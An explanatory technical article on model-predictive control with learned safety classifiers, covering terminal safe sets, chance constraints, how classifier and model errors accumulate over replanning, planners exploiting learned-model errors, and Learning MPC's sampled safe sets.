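# Model-predictive control with learned safety classifiers

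## Background: predictive control, safe sets and chance constraints

Model-predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. The controller plans a sequence of actions for the next few steps, carries out only the first, observes the resulting state and plans again. The number of future steps in each plan is the horizon, written H or N. Engineers use MPC on vehicles, robot arms, chemical processes and the heating of buildings, largely because they can include limits, such as a wall or the end of a joint's travel, directly in the planning.

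In the classical form an engineer writes those limits as inequalities, but this is not always possible. In *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a surgical robot guides a cable past an obstacle using only camera images. A colour check on the current image shows whether the cable touches the obstacle. But the controller plans over predicted latent states, which are vectors of 32 numbers into which a neural network compresses the images, and a colour check does not work on those. *LS3* therefore trains classifiers. A constraint classifier estimates whether a state breaks a constraint, for example because the cable touches the obstacle. A safe-set classifier estimates whether a state belongs to the safe set, the states from which the controller is known or believed to be able to stay safe. The planner keeps only plans whose estimated risk stays below a set limit, so any guarantee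 of safety depends on how often the classifiers are wrong.

### One control cycle

A controller of this kind repeats the following steps, often many times a second.

1. Observe the current state, x(0), compressing it first into a latent state if the observation is an image.
2. Sample many candidate sequences of actions, u(0), …, u(H−1).
3. Predict, with a model of the machine's dynamics, the states x(1), …, x(H) to which each sequence would lead.
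4. Discard the sequences whose predicted states fail the safety tests.
5. Pick the remaining sequence with the best score for the task.
6. Execute u(0), drop the rest of the plan, and return to step 1.

MPC is a form of feedback because it drops most of each plan and makes a new one from a measured state. If it followed a fixed sequence of actions instead, the model's errors would accumulate uncorrected. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, give more practical reasons for choosing MPC over training a neural network to map states to actions: it is simple to implement, requires no gradients, and doesn't require the task's length to be specified in advance.

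### The optimization problem

Steps 2 to 5 are an approximate solution of one optimization problem:

```
choose      u(0), …, u(H−1)
to maximize E[ Σ r(x(k), u(k)) + V(x(H)) ]    sum over k = 0, …, H−1
subject to  x(k+1) ~ f(x(k), u(k))            k = 0, …, H−1
            P[ x(k) ∈ X ] ≥ 1 − δ_C           k = 1, …, H−1
            P[ x(H) ∈ S ] ≥ 1 − δ_S
```

r is the reward for one step, and V estimates the reward after the plan ends. The model f gives a probability distribution over the next state. X is the set of allowed states, and S, a subset of X, is the safe set. δ_C and δ_S are the risks the designer will tolerate. The line with X is the constraint test for the intermediate states, and the line with S is the terminal test for the last state only.

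Different fields fill in this template differently. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) states the standard version for robots, in which f predicts the next state exactly, both tests hold with certainty and the controller minimizes a cost. Wilcox and colleagues instead learn the model, the rewards and both tests. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, sorts safety requirements into three levels. A hard constraint must always hold, a probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability, and a soft constraint adds a penalty to the cost when it is broken. Setting δ_C to zero turns the probabilistic constraint into a hard one.

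The value estimate V and the safe set S both concern what happens after the plan ends, but one alone is not enough. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a terminal cost can penalize a bad final state, but only the terminal set can rule it out.

### A car that cannot stop in time

A car that travels at its top speed of 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If a wall stands 8 m ahead, a collision is already unavoidable. But if the controller plans only five steps of 0.1 s each, a plan at full speed reaches just 5 m, so every predicted state is at least 3 m clear of the wall and the plan passes the constraint test.

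Replanning does not help. If the score rewards progress, the controller holds full speed for three steps, until the wall is 5 m away. A full-speed plan would now reach the wall, so it fails for the first time. Full braking still passes because it carries the car only 4.375 m in the half second the plan covers. After one step of full braking, the car is moving at 9.5 m/s with 4.025 m to go. Even full braking would now cover 4.125 m in half a second, so no permitted plan exists, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. If it had braked immediately, from 8 m, it would have hit at about 4.5 m/s.

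What was missing is a condition on the last predicted state: the distance left must exceed the distance needed to stop. With d for the distance to the wall in metres and v for the speed in metres per second, that is

d(H) > v(H)²/10.

Suppose the controller applies this test earlier, at 14 m from the wall. A plan to stay at full speed fails because it ends 9 m from the wall at a speed that takes 10 m to stop from. A plan with three steps at full speed and two of full braking passes because it ends 9.1 m away at 9 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 8.1 m. The controller executes the first step of this plan and then replans, and it starts to brake in time. At 8 m and full speed, no plan passes. The terminal test prevents the car from reaching such a position but can't help once the car is there.

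The same failure appears in published simulations. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, runs a controller with a five-step horizon and no terminal set. The first five plans are feasible, but the fifth ends at the edge of the allowed region, and at the next step the optimization problem has no solution. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) simulates a vehicle that has to stay within boundaries. Without a terminal constraint, the vehicle can reach states near the edge from which the controller finds no way to keep it inside. The simulated runs stay within bounds when the paper's robust terminal constraint is added.

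A longer horizon would also solve the problem. For the car, 21 steps would be enough, instead of five. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) acknowledges that a sufficiently long horizon works, but notes that the necessary length may be unknown, or too long to compute with between one action and the next. Another option is to keep the horizon short and require every plan to end at rest. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a course text, assigns students a version of this in which each plan must end exactly at the target state, and notes that this makes the controller suboptimal and can require a longer horizon. The car can slow by only 2.5 m/s in half a second, so a controller that must end each five-step plan at a standstill can never let it drive faster than that.

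### Control invariance and recursive feasibility

The stopping-distance condition works because the car's safe set, all the states with d > v²/10, is control-invariant. A set A within the allowed states X is control-invariant if for every state x in A, some allowed action u keeps the next state f(x, u) in A. One step of full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a car that could stop before the step can still stop after it, and a car at rest can stay at rest.

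If S is control-invariant and the model is exact, the controller is recursively feasible, meaning that if a permitted plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The controller can always fall back on the old plan by dropping its first action and adding a final one that keeps the state inside S. Replanning alone does not guarantee this, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes.

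Each condition in that statement can fail. The model may be wrong, or a gust of wind may push the machine off its predicted path. The constraints may also change. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the car's safe set shrinks between one step and the next, and a plan that passed before may now fail. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that the usual argument then no longer applies. The set may also not be invariant to begin with. The formula for a car on a straight road fits on one line, but most robots have nonlinear dynamics, and nobody can compute a large control-invariant set for them exactly. Researchers approximate one numerically, usually with a neural network, and Lunardi and colleagues point out that the guarantees that rest on invariance no longer hold if the approximation is not exactly invariant.

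### Risk per state, per plan and per task

When the dynamics are uncertain, requiring that constraints hold with certainty often leaves the controller with no feasible action. Designers therefore use chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation to a stated value. The term does not specify what the probability refers to, and three interpretations matter here.

A chance constraint on one state limits the risk at each predicted step separately: P[x(k) ∈ X] ≥ 1 − δ for every k. The constraint test above has this form. A chance constraint on one plan limits the probability of a violation at any step up to the horizon: P[x(1) ∈ X and … and x(H) ∈ X] ≥ 1 − δ. A chance constraint on the whole task covers every state the machine actually visits as it replans. The probability of at least one violation during the task is the task-level risk, which is usually what an owner or a regulator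 cares about.

These readings can give very different risks. If each of five predicted states carries a 2% risk of violation, the risk of the plan may be as low as 2%, when the same outcomes cause violations at every step, or as high as 10%, when the violations at each step come from different outcomes. Papers do not always distinguish the readings. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, point out that authors use "joint chance constraint" for all three, and avoid the term for that reason. *LS3* combines two of them. Wilcox and colleagues state their objective as a limit on the probability of violation over the task, but the planner meant to meet that limit constrains the risk of each predicted state.

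Per-state limits bound the risk over a whole task, but only loosely. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, derive the per-state limit that suffices in every case. To be 90% sure of completing a 100-step task without a violation, a designer who uses only per-state limits must require 99.9% certainty of safety at each step. Wang and Gros consider this very conservative for long tasks because it ignores the correlation between successive steps.

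Wang and Gros's own proposal directly constrains the probability of completing the whole task safely, which changes what recursive feasibility can mean. Even a policy that starts with a 90% chance of success may, after a run of bad luck, reach a state from which success is much less likely, and replanning cannot guarantee a return to 90%. Their controller therefore requires only that each new plan have a probability of finishing safely that is at least a fixed fraction of the old plan's probability from the current state. The old plan always meets this requirement, so a permitted plan always exists, and the probability of completing the task safely is at least the initial probability multiplied by all the fractions. However, every plan must extend to the end of the task. Wang and Gros left the fixed, shorter horizon of ordinary MPC to future work, and in 2022 they knew of no stochastic MPC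 scheme that rigorously guaranteed a limit on task-level risk.

Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023), in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, interpret the chance constraint as a long-run average, the share of time steps at which the constraint holds. This is a sensible requirement for the temperature of an office but not for collision avoidance, because a car can avoid collision at 99% of time steps and still crash.

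### Turning a probability into a count

The planner uses simulation to estimate the probability that a neural network's predictions will stay within a region defined by another neural network, because no formula gives that probability. The simulation requires a model that can produce many different futures from the same plan.

Chua and colleagues built such a model, called an ensemble dynamics model, from five neural networks. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and the spread represents randomness in the system itself, such as sensor noise. Each network also trains on its own resample of the recorded data. Their predictions tend to diverge more where data are scarce, so their disagreement indicates uncertainty due to limited data. To predict the outcome of a plan, the method makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by drawing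 its next state from one of the five networks. This produces 20 simulated rollouts of the plan. On four simulated control tasks, the method matched the final performance of a standard learning algorithm in fewer than 100 trials, and in most comparisons the ensemble that captured both kinds of uncertainty did best. The experiments measured reward and imposed no safety constraints.

The controller checks a chance constraint by counting the rollouts that violate it. The constraint classifier labels each predicted state in each rollout. If the limit is 0.2 per state, a plan passes when at most 4 of its 20 rollouts violate the constraint at every step. The safe-set classifier labels the 20 final states, and the terminal test counts those in the same way.

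Most of the systems in this field search for good plans with the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, keeps the best, fits a new distribution to these and draws again. In three of their four tasks, Wilcox and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences per round, simulated each 20 times, kept the best 100 and ran five rounds, for a total of 100,000 short rollouts per robot action. Their program gives violating trajectories a large negative reward instead of discarding them outright, so they drop out of the best 100 as long as enough safer ones exist.

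Counting violations in 20 rollouts has two weaknesses, and more rollouts fix only the first, which is imprecision. Under a 5% limit, which allows one violation in 20, a plan with a 10% risk under the model passes about 39% of the time. With 200 rollouts, it would pass about 1% of the time. The second weakness is that the model itself may be wrong. If all five networks share an error, or the classifier is wrong about a whole region, the same error affects every rollout, and even 20,000 rollouts would not correct it.

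### Two ways for a classifier to be wrong

A classifier gives each state a score between 0 and 1 and labels the state safe or unsafe by comparing the score with a threshold. A false acceptance is an unsafe state or plan labelled safe, and a false rejection is a safe one labelled unsafe. Moving the threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other.

False acceptance threatens safety directly. In the earlier example of the car 8 m from the wall, even full braking leaves the car 3.6 m away after five steps, moving at 7.5 m/s and needing 5.6 m to stop. If the safe-set classifier wrongly accepts that final state, the plan passes and the terminal test gives no protection. CEM increases the risk because it searches for the plans with the highest reward, and driving fast toward a wall often scores well until the end. The search can therefore favor plans that end in a single wrongly accepted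 region, even if the classifier is right almost everywhere else. How such errors add up over a whole task depends on how often the controller replans and how much the errors coincide.

False rejection can destroy recursive feasibility, just as false acceptance can, although sometimes it only makes the controller more cautious. A classifier that requires 50% more stopping distance than the car needs still describes a control-invariant set, and a car that starts inside that set merely brakes earlier. But suppose that the training data contained no slow driving, and that the classifier rejects every state below 5 m/s. Everything it accepts is safe. A car 4 m from the wall at 5 m/s needs only 2.5 m to stop. If it brakes, it drops below 5 m/s and the classifier rejects the final state. If it holds its speed, it ends 1.5 m from the wall, too close to stop. No permitted plan exists, even though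 the car could stop safely. Lunardi and colleagues note more generally that a set lying wholly inside the largest control-invariant set need not itself be invariant.

What the controller does when no plan passes the safety test matters as much as the threshold. It can hand over to a trusted backup controller that, for instance, brakes to a halt, or it can loosen the test. Wilcox and colleagues multiply the threshold of the safe-set classifier by 0.8 and restart the search, repeating this until a plan passes. Capone and colleagues add slack to the constraints, starting with the earliest predicted steps, until the problem has a solution again. Loosening the test keeps the machine moving and does no harm if the rejection was wrong, but if it was right, the controller now accepts an unsafe plan.

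## A worked example: how classifier errors add up when a controller replans

A hypothetical robot crosses a warehouse in 100 decisions, one every tenth of a second. At each decision, it plans five steps ahead and discards every plan in which any predicted state has more than a 5% risk of touching a shelf. It then executes the first action of the best remaining plan and replans. The task ends if the robot touches a shelf.

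### One hundred small risks

The limit of 5% per state allows a five-step plan to carry a risk of up to 25%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If the violations at the five steps are independent, the maximum is 22.6%.

The robot executes only one step of each plan, however, so the task-level risk depends on the executed steps. Let p(k) be the probability of a violation at step k, given that none has happened before. The probability of finishing the task safely is

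(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(100)).

The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each p(k) is conditional on the earlier steps. If the robot uses its full 5% at every step, it finishes safely with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and the task-level risk is 99.4%.

| Risk at each executed step | Risk over 100 steps | Risk over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | above 99.99% |
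| 1% | 63.4% | above 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | above 99.99% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 99.3% |

To keep the task-level risk below 5%, a designer using the union bound would limit the risk at each step to 5%/100 = 0.05%, a hundredth of the robot's original limit. The exact limit for a constant risk is 0.051%, so the union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary here. It becomes overly strict when the designer limits each step's risk as seen from the start of the task and a single cause, such as a worn brake, would produce violations at many steps.

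The same robot passes if the constraint is read as a 95% limit on the long-run average, the kind that Capone and colleagues use. If the robot could touch a shelf and carry on, it would touch one at about 5 of its 100 steps.

Ten thousand steps take this robot about 17 minutes. If p(k) is at least some fixed p above zero at every step, the chance of n safe steps is at most (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. The right-hand column of the table illustrates this. At p = 0.1%, the chance of staying safe halves every 693 steps, or every 69 seconds.

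Lasting safety therefore requires the risk per step to shrink quickly enough for its sum over all steps to stay finite. A risk that starts at 2.5% and halves at each later step adds up to at most 5%, however long the robot runs. A risk of 5%/k at step k also shrinks, but its sum grows without limit, so the robot is still certain to fail eventually. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) expresses this requirement in terms of first violations. The probability of ever violating the constraint is the sum, over all steps t, of the probability that the first violation happens at step t, so this sum must not exceed the allowed risk.

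One might think that only bounded disturbances could satisfy this condition. Cordiano and colleagues show otherwise, using a system whose controller shrinks the expected squared distance from a target by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, up to a constant c. If every forbidden state lies at a squared distance of at least a from the target, the probability of a violation at step t is at most cρ^t‖x(0)‖²/a, and the sum over all steps is at most

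c‖x(0)‖² / (a(1 − ρ)).

With c = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a system that starts at a tenth of the distance to the nearest forbidden state has a lifetime risk of at most 2%. The disturbances may be unbounded, but they must fade as the system settles. The warehouse robot does not meet this condition if its wheels slip at every step by a random amount drawn from a bell curve of constant width. In any bounded space, such slips leave a minimum risk at every step that no controller can remove.

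### What twenty clean rollouts establish

The robot has to estimate p(k) from simulated rollouts, say 20 per plan. If none of them breaks the constraint, the 95% upper bound on the risk under the model is 13.9%, nearly three times the 5% limit, because a plan with that risk would still produce 20 clean rollouts with probability (1 − 0.139)^20, or about 5%. One violation in 20, which the limit also allows, gives an upper bound of 21.6%.

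An upper bound of 1% takes 299 rollouts without a violation, and the 0.05% bound that the robot needs takes 5,990. If the robot tested 5,000 candidate plans per decision, the number Wilcox and colleagues use in most of their tasks, it would have to simulate about 30 million rollouts every tenth of a second.

These counts also assume that the planner settled on the plan before it drew the rollouts. If it picks the plan because its rollouts came out clean, luck enters the choice. Of 100 plans with a true risk of 10%, about 12 will show no violation in 20 rollouts, and a planner that looks only at the counts cannot tell them from safe ones. For plans optimized against the samples themselves, Wang and Gros use a formula from the theory of sampled optimization problems,

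N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

where ε is the risk to rule out, β the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d the number of quantities the planner optimizes. For a five-step plan with one number per action, ε = 1% and β = 5%, it gives 1,600 rollouts instead of 299. The formula comes from convex problems, such as Wang and Gros's linear system with flat constraint boundaries, and a search through neural networks is not one. A simpler precaution is to draw fresh rollouts for the chosen plan only. Then 299 are enough again, as long as the planner does not keep testing further plans until one passes.

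All of this concerns sampling error. No number of rollouts corrects a wrong model or a wrong classifier.

### A search that finds the classifier's mistakes

Suppose that at one decision the search generates 100 shortcuts past the corner of a shelf. All of them are unsafe, and all score better than every safe plan. The classifier has a 2% chance of missing each one. Since the planner takes the best-scoring plan that passes the classifier, it takes an unsafe one whenever the classifier misses at least one shortcut. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.98^100 = 86.7%. Reducing that probability to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.05% per shortcut. If every one of the 100 decisions offered 100 such shortcuts, keeping the probability of taking any unsafe plan during the task to 5% would require a miss rate of about five per million.

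Real classifiers make correlated errors because similar states get similar scores. In the extreme case, the classifier has a 2% chance of missing all 100 shortcuts and otherwise catches them all, so the chance of an unsafe choice is 2%. If the shortcuts fall into ten families of ten, and the classifier is right or wrong about each family as a whole, the chance is 18.3%.

Correlation helps less than you would expect from these numbers. The 2% is an average over classifiers that training might have produced, but the engineer installs only one. If that one has the flaw, the robot can take the shortcut at every decision where it is available, and so can every other robot with the same software. The errors may also occupy one region that contains 2% of all possible shortcuts. A random draw of 100 shortcuts has an 86.7% chance of including at least one from that region, and a draw of 1,000 almost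 always includes one. CEM then concentrates its next draws there.

Statisticians call the underlying effect the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one whose value is overestimated. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives the name "optimizer's curse", from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Good average accuracy does not prevent the effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on average and errs only in a small region with little data. The optimizer picks an option in that region, and none of the predicted benefit is real.

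### Evidence from planners with learned models

In an early demonstration, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*) trained a neural network on records of a simulated chemical reactor under conventional control. They then used the network to optimize the settings of three valves, aiming to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h. When they applied the optimized plan without feedback, the reactor diverged far from the network's prediction and its pressure exceeded the safety limit of 300 kPa. They describe planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model.

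Tian, Wen and Li (2026) report the most direct measurements in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They studied planners that search for actions whose predicted latent state is closest to a goal, running CEM for 30 rounds and executing the current plan after each one. In a task where an agent has to move through a door in a wall, the share of 148 problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that at least one earlier plan had solved.

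Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this loss ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven and at most 8% in the other six. So exploitation is common, but a long search doesn't always produce it.

To see why plans got worse, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At round 20 it was only 44%, so by then the search was selecting candidates mostly on model error.

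Tian and colleagues also traced the error to the training data, where the stored positions recorded only half the movement visible in the images. The model had therefore learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent, although its validation loss looked normal. The planner exploited this systematic error by choosing actions that were too large. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the loss fell from 52% to 5% and final success rose to 82%. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, the usual remedy with ensembles, raised success to only 61%.

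The predicted cost was barely better than a coin toss at separating plans that would fail from plans that would succeed, and the distance from the predicted final state to the training data was slightly worse than a coin toss. Using a small network to infer the planned actions from the predicted states, and penalizing mismatches between the inferred and planned actions, raised success from 39% to 76% without any correction of the labels.

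The effect also occurs with learned scores. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robots that plan with reward models trained on preferences between behaviours. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task. When a perfect scorer replaced the learned model, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task. Ordinary checks on held-out data did not reveal the problem, and the paper concludes that one can check a scorer only where the planner will optimize it.

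*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), however, finds no sign that its combined gradient-and-sampling method exploits the model more than sampling alone, although one might expect following gradients to do so. All the gradient-based and sampling planners it compares predicted more return than they received, by roughly 2.1 points with a 10-step horizon and 2.5 with a 30-step one, but the gap was nearly the same for every planner. The paper attributes the overestimate at least partly to how the value estimate was trained.

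*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is inevitable when the class of available policies is rich enough, but also gives conditions that rule out exploitation under a weaker definition. It describes small, rare ranking errors as unlikely to matter for safety.

Apart from the reactor experiment, these experiments measured reward or success, so they don't show how often a planner chooses an unsafe plan that a safety classifier accepts. The same mechanism applies to safety classifiers, because a planner that maximizes a score among the plans that pass a test can score higher when the test wrongly passes a plan. But the 86.7% figure can't be applied to other tasks, since it depends on how many high-scoring unsafe plans a task offers.

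### Where the risk at one predicted step comes from

A short derivation separates the sources of error. Fix one plan and one predicted step. Let Q be the model's distribution over the state at that step and P the true distribution. Let V be the set of states that really violate the constraint and F the set that the classifier flags. The total-variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of states. In particular, they cannot differ by more than this on V:

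```
P(V) ≤ Q(V) + TV(P, Q)
```

Under the model, the classifier either flags a violating state or misses it:

```
Q(V) = Q(V and F) + Q(V and not F)
     ≤ Q(F) + Q(V and not F)
```

Putting the two together gives

```
P(V) ≤ Q(F) + Q(V and not F) + TV(P, Q)
```

The true risk is thus at most the sum of the flagged probability, the missed probability and the model error. If the missed probability is 1% and the model error is 2%, the planner must keep the flagged probability at or below 2% to guarantee a true risk of at most 5%.

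Of these, the planner can estimate only the flagged probability. When none of the 20 rollouts raises a flag, the 95% upper bound on that probability is again 13.9%.

The missed probability depends on the plan as well as the classifier. A classifier may miss 2% of the unsafe states in a test set, but if the search finds a plan whose predicted state lies entirely in the missed region, that plan's flagged probability is 0% and its missed probability is 100%. Statistical calibration on held-out data can bound the miss rate for states drawn the same way as that data, but a planner's search draws states differently.

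Total variation is a strict measure of model error because it doesn't depend on how far apart the predicted and true states are. Suppose the robot's true position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the model's only error is to place the center 1 cm off. The total-variation distance is 4%. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the same error gives 38%. If the motion is fully predictable, it gives 100%, which makes the bound useless even when the nearest shelf is metres away. For precise machines, a distance margin around the obstacles works better.

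Model error also grows along the plan. If the model's one-step prediction is wrong by at most 1% in total variation from any state, the error after five steps can reach about 5%. In practice, the one-step error does not stay constant, because the search moves into unfamiliar states. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimized actions drive a model into parts of the latent space rarely covered in training, where its errors are large, and how even small errors then accumulate.

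The inequality takes V as given, so the bound does not cover any harm that V leaves out, such as a spill that the robot causes without touching a shelf. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, distinguishes such omissions from wrong predictions. It notes that meeting a cost limit inside a model does not establish that the model predicted the real cost correctly or that the limit covers every relevant harm.

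### What replanning corrects and what it renews

Replanning removes much of the accumulated prediction error because each new plan starts from a measured state. An unsafe plan also doesn't always lead to a collision, because the robot executes only the plan's first action. If a safe path still exists from the resulting state, a later plan can follow it.

In the door task of Tian and colleagues, a planner that stopped each search after 10 rounds solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% when it could make a second. Their agent could fail with the first plan and still try again, but the warehouse robot benefits from a second plan only if it has not already touched a shelf while following the first.

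Replanning also renews the risk allowance. Suppose the robot starts with a plan whose total risk over the whole task is 5%. The first stretch is harmless and leads with equal probability to a lucky state, where the plan has no remaining risk, or an unlucky state, where it has a remaining risk of 10%. Now let the robot replan under a fresh 5% limit. In the lucky state, it may switch to a faster plan with a 5% risk. If it does, and the lowest risk available in the unlucky state is 10%, the risk for the whole task rises to 7.5%. The original risk averaged 5% because the lucky state's zero risk offset the unlucky state's 10%, and the faster plan removes that offset.

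Each of the 100 decisions allows another 5% risk, and the outcome depends on where in each plan that risk falls. A robot that always places the risk on the last predicted step, and always finds a safer plan before it gets there, may never touch a shelf. One that always places it on the first step fails with probability 99.4%, even though both robots satisfy the same limit at every decision. This is why, as Cordiano and colleagues note, the violation probability of a receding-horizon controller is difficult to work out even when every plan meets its constraint.

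The effects of the search can also compound over time. Many planners save computation by starting each search from the previous solution. Boney and colleagues point out that this amounts to more rounds of optimization per action and makes exploitation worse. When they added a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories to CEM on a simulated running robot, the average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, though the spread between runs was larger than this increase.

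### Limiting the risk of the whole mission

Stochastic MPC, which handles random disturbances, can avoid renewing the risk allowance at each replan by carrying the mission's remaining risk from one plan to the next. Wang and Gros's rule does this by requiring each new plan to keep at least a fraction γ of the old plan's chance of success. The rule relies on the averaging in the example above. If the robot never changes its plan, its remaining probability of success varies with chance, but the average over all possible outcomes, with failures counted as zero, stays at the initial value. With γ = 1, a robot in the lucky state must find a new plan with no risk or keep the old one, and the task-level risk stays at 5%.

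With γ below 1, each replan multiplies the guaranteed probability of success by γ. Wang and Gros simulated an 11-step mission with an initial requirement of 98% and γ = 0.99 at each of the ten replans, which guarantees 0.98 × 0.99^10 = 88.6%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. They attribute the higher success rate to their sampling method, which requires more rollouts than necessary and so makes the plans overcautious. Over the warehouse robot's 99 replans, the same γ would guarantee 36%. To guarantee 95%, γ would have to be about 0.9997, and the robot would have to estimate its chance of success that precisely. For a probability near 98%, each estimate would need about two million rollouts to bring the standard error down to 0.01 percentage points.

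Another way to carry the risk forward is to record past violations in the state. Cordiano and colleagues add a state variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. A second variable equals 1 only at the step where this drop happens, so its expected sum over time is the probability of ever violating the constraint. A limit on the probability of violation over the whole mission then becomes a limit on an expected sum of per-step terms, which standard methods can handle by penalizing violations and adjusting the penalty until the limit holds. They do this before deployment, using a neural network to approximate the optimal value function, and the horizon can be infinite. For missions of fixed length, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) solves a related problem as a linear program.

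A mission-wide limit on the probability of failure can reward deliberate failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give a minimal case in which one action has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses the failing action half the time. In their simulation of a delivery robot with a required success rate of 60%, the standard controller sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. Schmid and colleagues instead minimize the cost of successful runs only, since the battery charge left in a crashed drone doesn't matter. This reduced the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7, but it can increase the cost of failed runs.

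Wang and Gros require the exact probability law of the next state, an exactly measured state, an exact test of the constraint, and plans that extend to the end of the mission. Cordiano and colleagues drop only the last requirement. If the warehouse robot replaces the exact probability law with a learned model and the exact constraint test with a classifier, the inequality for one predicted step also applies to the path of the whole mission. The true mission risk is then at most the probability that the classifier flags some state on the path, plus the probability that the path contains a violation the classifier misses, plus the model error over 100 steps. A one-step model error of 0.1% can grow to 9.5% over 100 steps, which exceeds the entire 5% risk allowance.

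*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) avoids counting the risk of model error again at every step. It assumes a set that contains the model's error at all times and in all states together, with a stated probability such as 99%. The remaining 1% then counts once for the whole task, however many decisions the task has. But the designer has to justify a claim about every state, including those without data. The risk from random disturbances is still limited at each time step individually, so a limit for the whole task again has to come from the union bound.

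## From Learning MPC to SAVED: safe sets built from past successes

Nobody can compute a large control-invariant set for most robots, so Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) build one from experience in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*. Their method, Learning MPC, suits machines that repeat one task from the same starting state, such as a race car practising on one track. If the machine has reached its target without breaking a constraint, it can do so again from every state it passed through on the way.

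### Recorded states as a safe set

The sampled safe set contains every state that the machine visited in a successful run. It is control-invariant by construction, because the action recorded at each state leads to the next recorded state, and the machine can stay at rest at the target. For each state x in the set, the controller also stores Q(x), the cost accumulated between x and the target, or the lowest such cost if several runs passed through x.

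In each new run, the planner repeatedly solves this problem:

```
choose      u(0), …, u(N−1)
to minimize Σ h(x(k), u(k)) + Q(x(N))      sum over k = 0, …, N−1
subject to  x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))         k = 0, …, N−1
            x(k) ∈ X                       k = 0, …, N−1
            x(N) ∈ S
```

Here h is the cost of one step, f the exact dynamics, X the set of allowed states and S the sampled safe set from all earlier runs. Only the last state of a plan has to lie in S, so the plan may leave the old path and take a shorter one, as long as it reaches a recorded state within N steps. After each successful run, the controller adds the visited states to S.

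The method needs one successful run to start, but that run can be a poor one. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest following a path at very low speed.

### Why a permitted plan always exists

The proof of recursive feasibility is by induction on the steps of a run. At the first step, the machine is in the same state as at the start of an earlier successful run, so the first N actions of that run would take it through the same states again. Those states are all allowed and the last one is in S, so a permitted plan exists.

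Now suppose that the controller has a permitted plan u(0), …, u(N−1) with predicted states x(1), …, x(N), and executes u(0).

1. The model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, so it arrives at x(1).
2. The remaining actions u(1), …, u(N−1) lead from there through x(2), …, x(N), as predicted. These states are all allowed.
3. Since x(N) is in S, some earlier run visited exactly this state. Let v be the action the machine took there.
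4. Action v leads to the next state of that earlier run, which is also allowed and also in S.

The sequence u(1), …, u(N−1), v is therefore a permitted plan at the next step, and the argument repeats from there. The controller does not have to use this plan, but its existence means the search always has at least one permitted plan to return.

### Why the cost never rises from run to run

The same shifted plan shows that practice does not make the controller worse. The shifted plan leaves out the cost of u(0), which has already been incurred. It adds the step v at the end, but the cost of v plus the estimate Q at the state after it is no more than Q(x(N)), because Q records the cost the earlier run incurred from there. The planned cost therefore falls at every step by at least the cost just incurred. Summing these decreases over the run shows that its total cost is no more than the planned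 cost at the start.

That first plan, in turn, costs no more than the whole previous run, because the planner could have chosen the previous run's first N actions. Putting the two together gives

cost of run j ≤ cost of the first plan in run j ≤ cost of run j−1.

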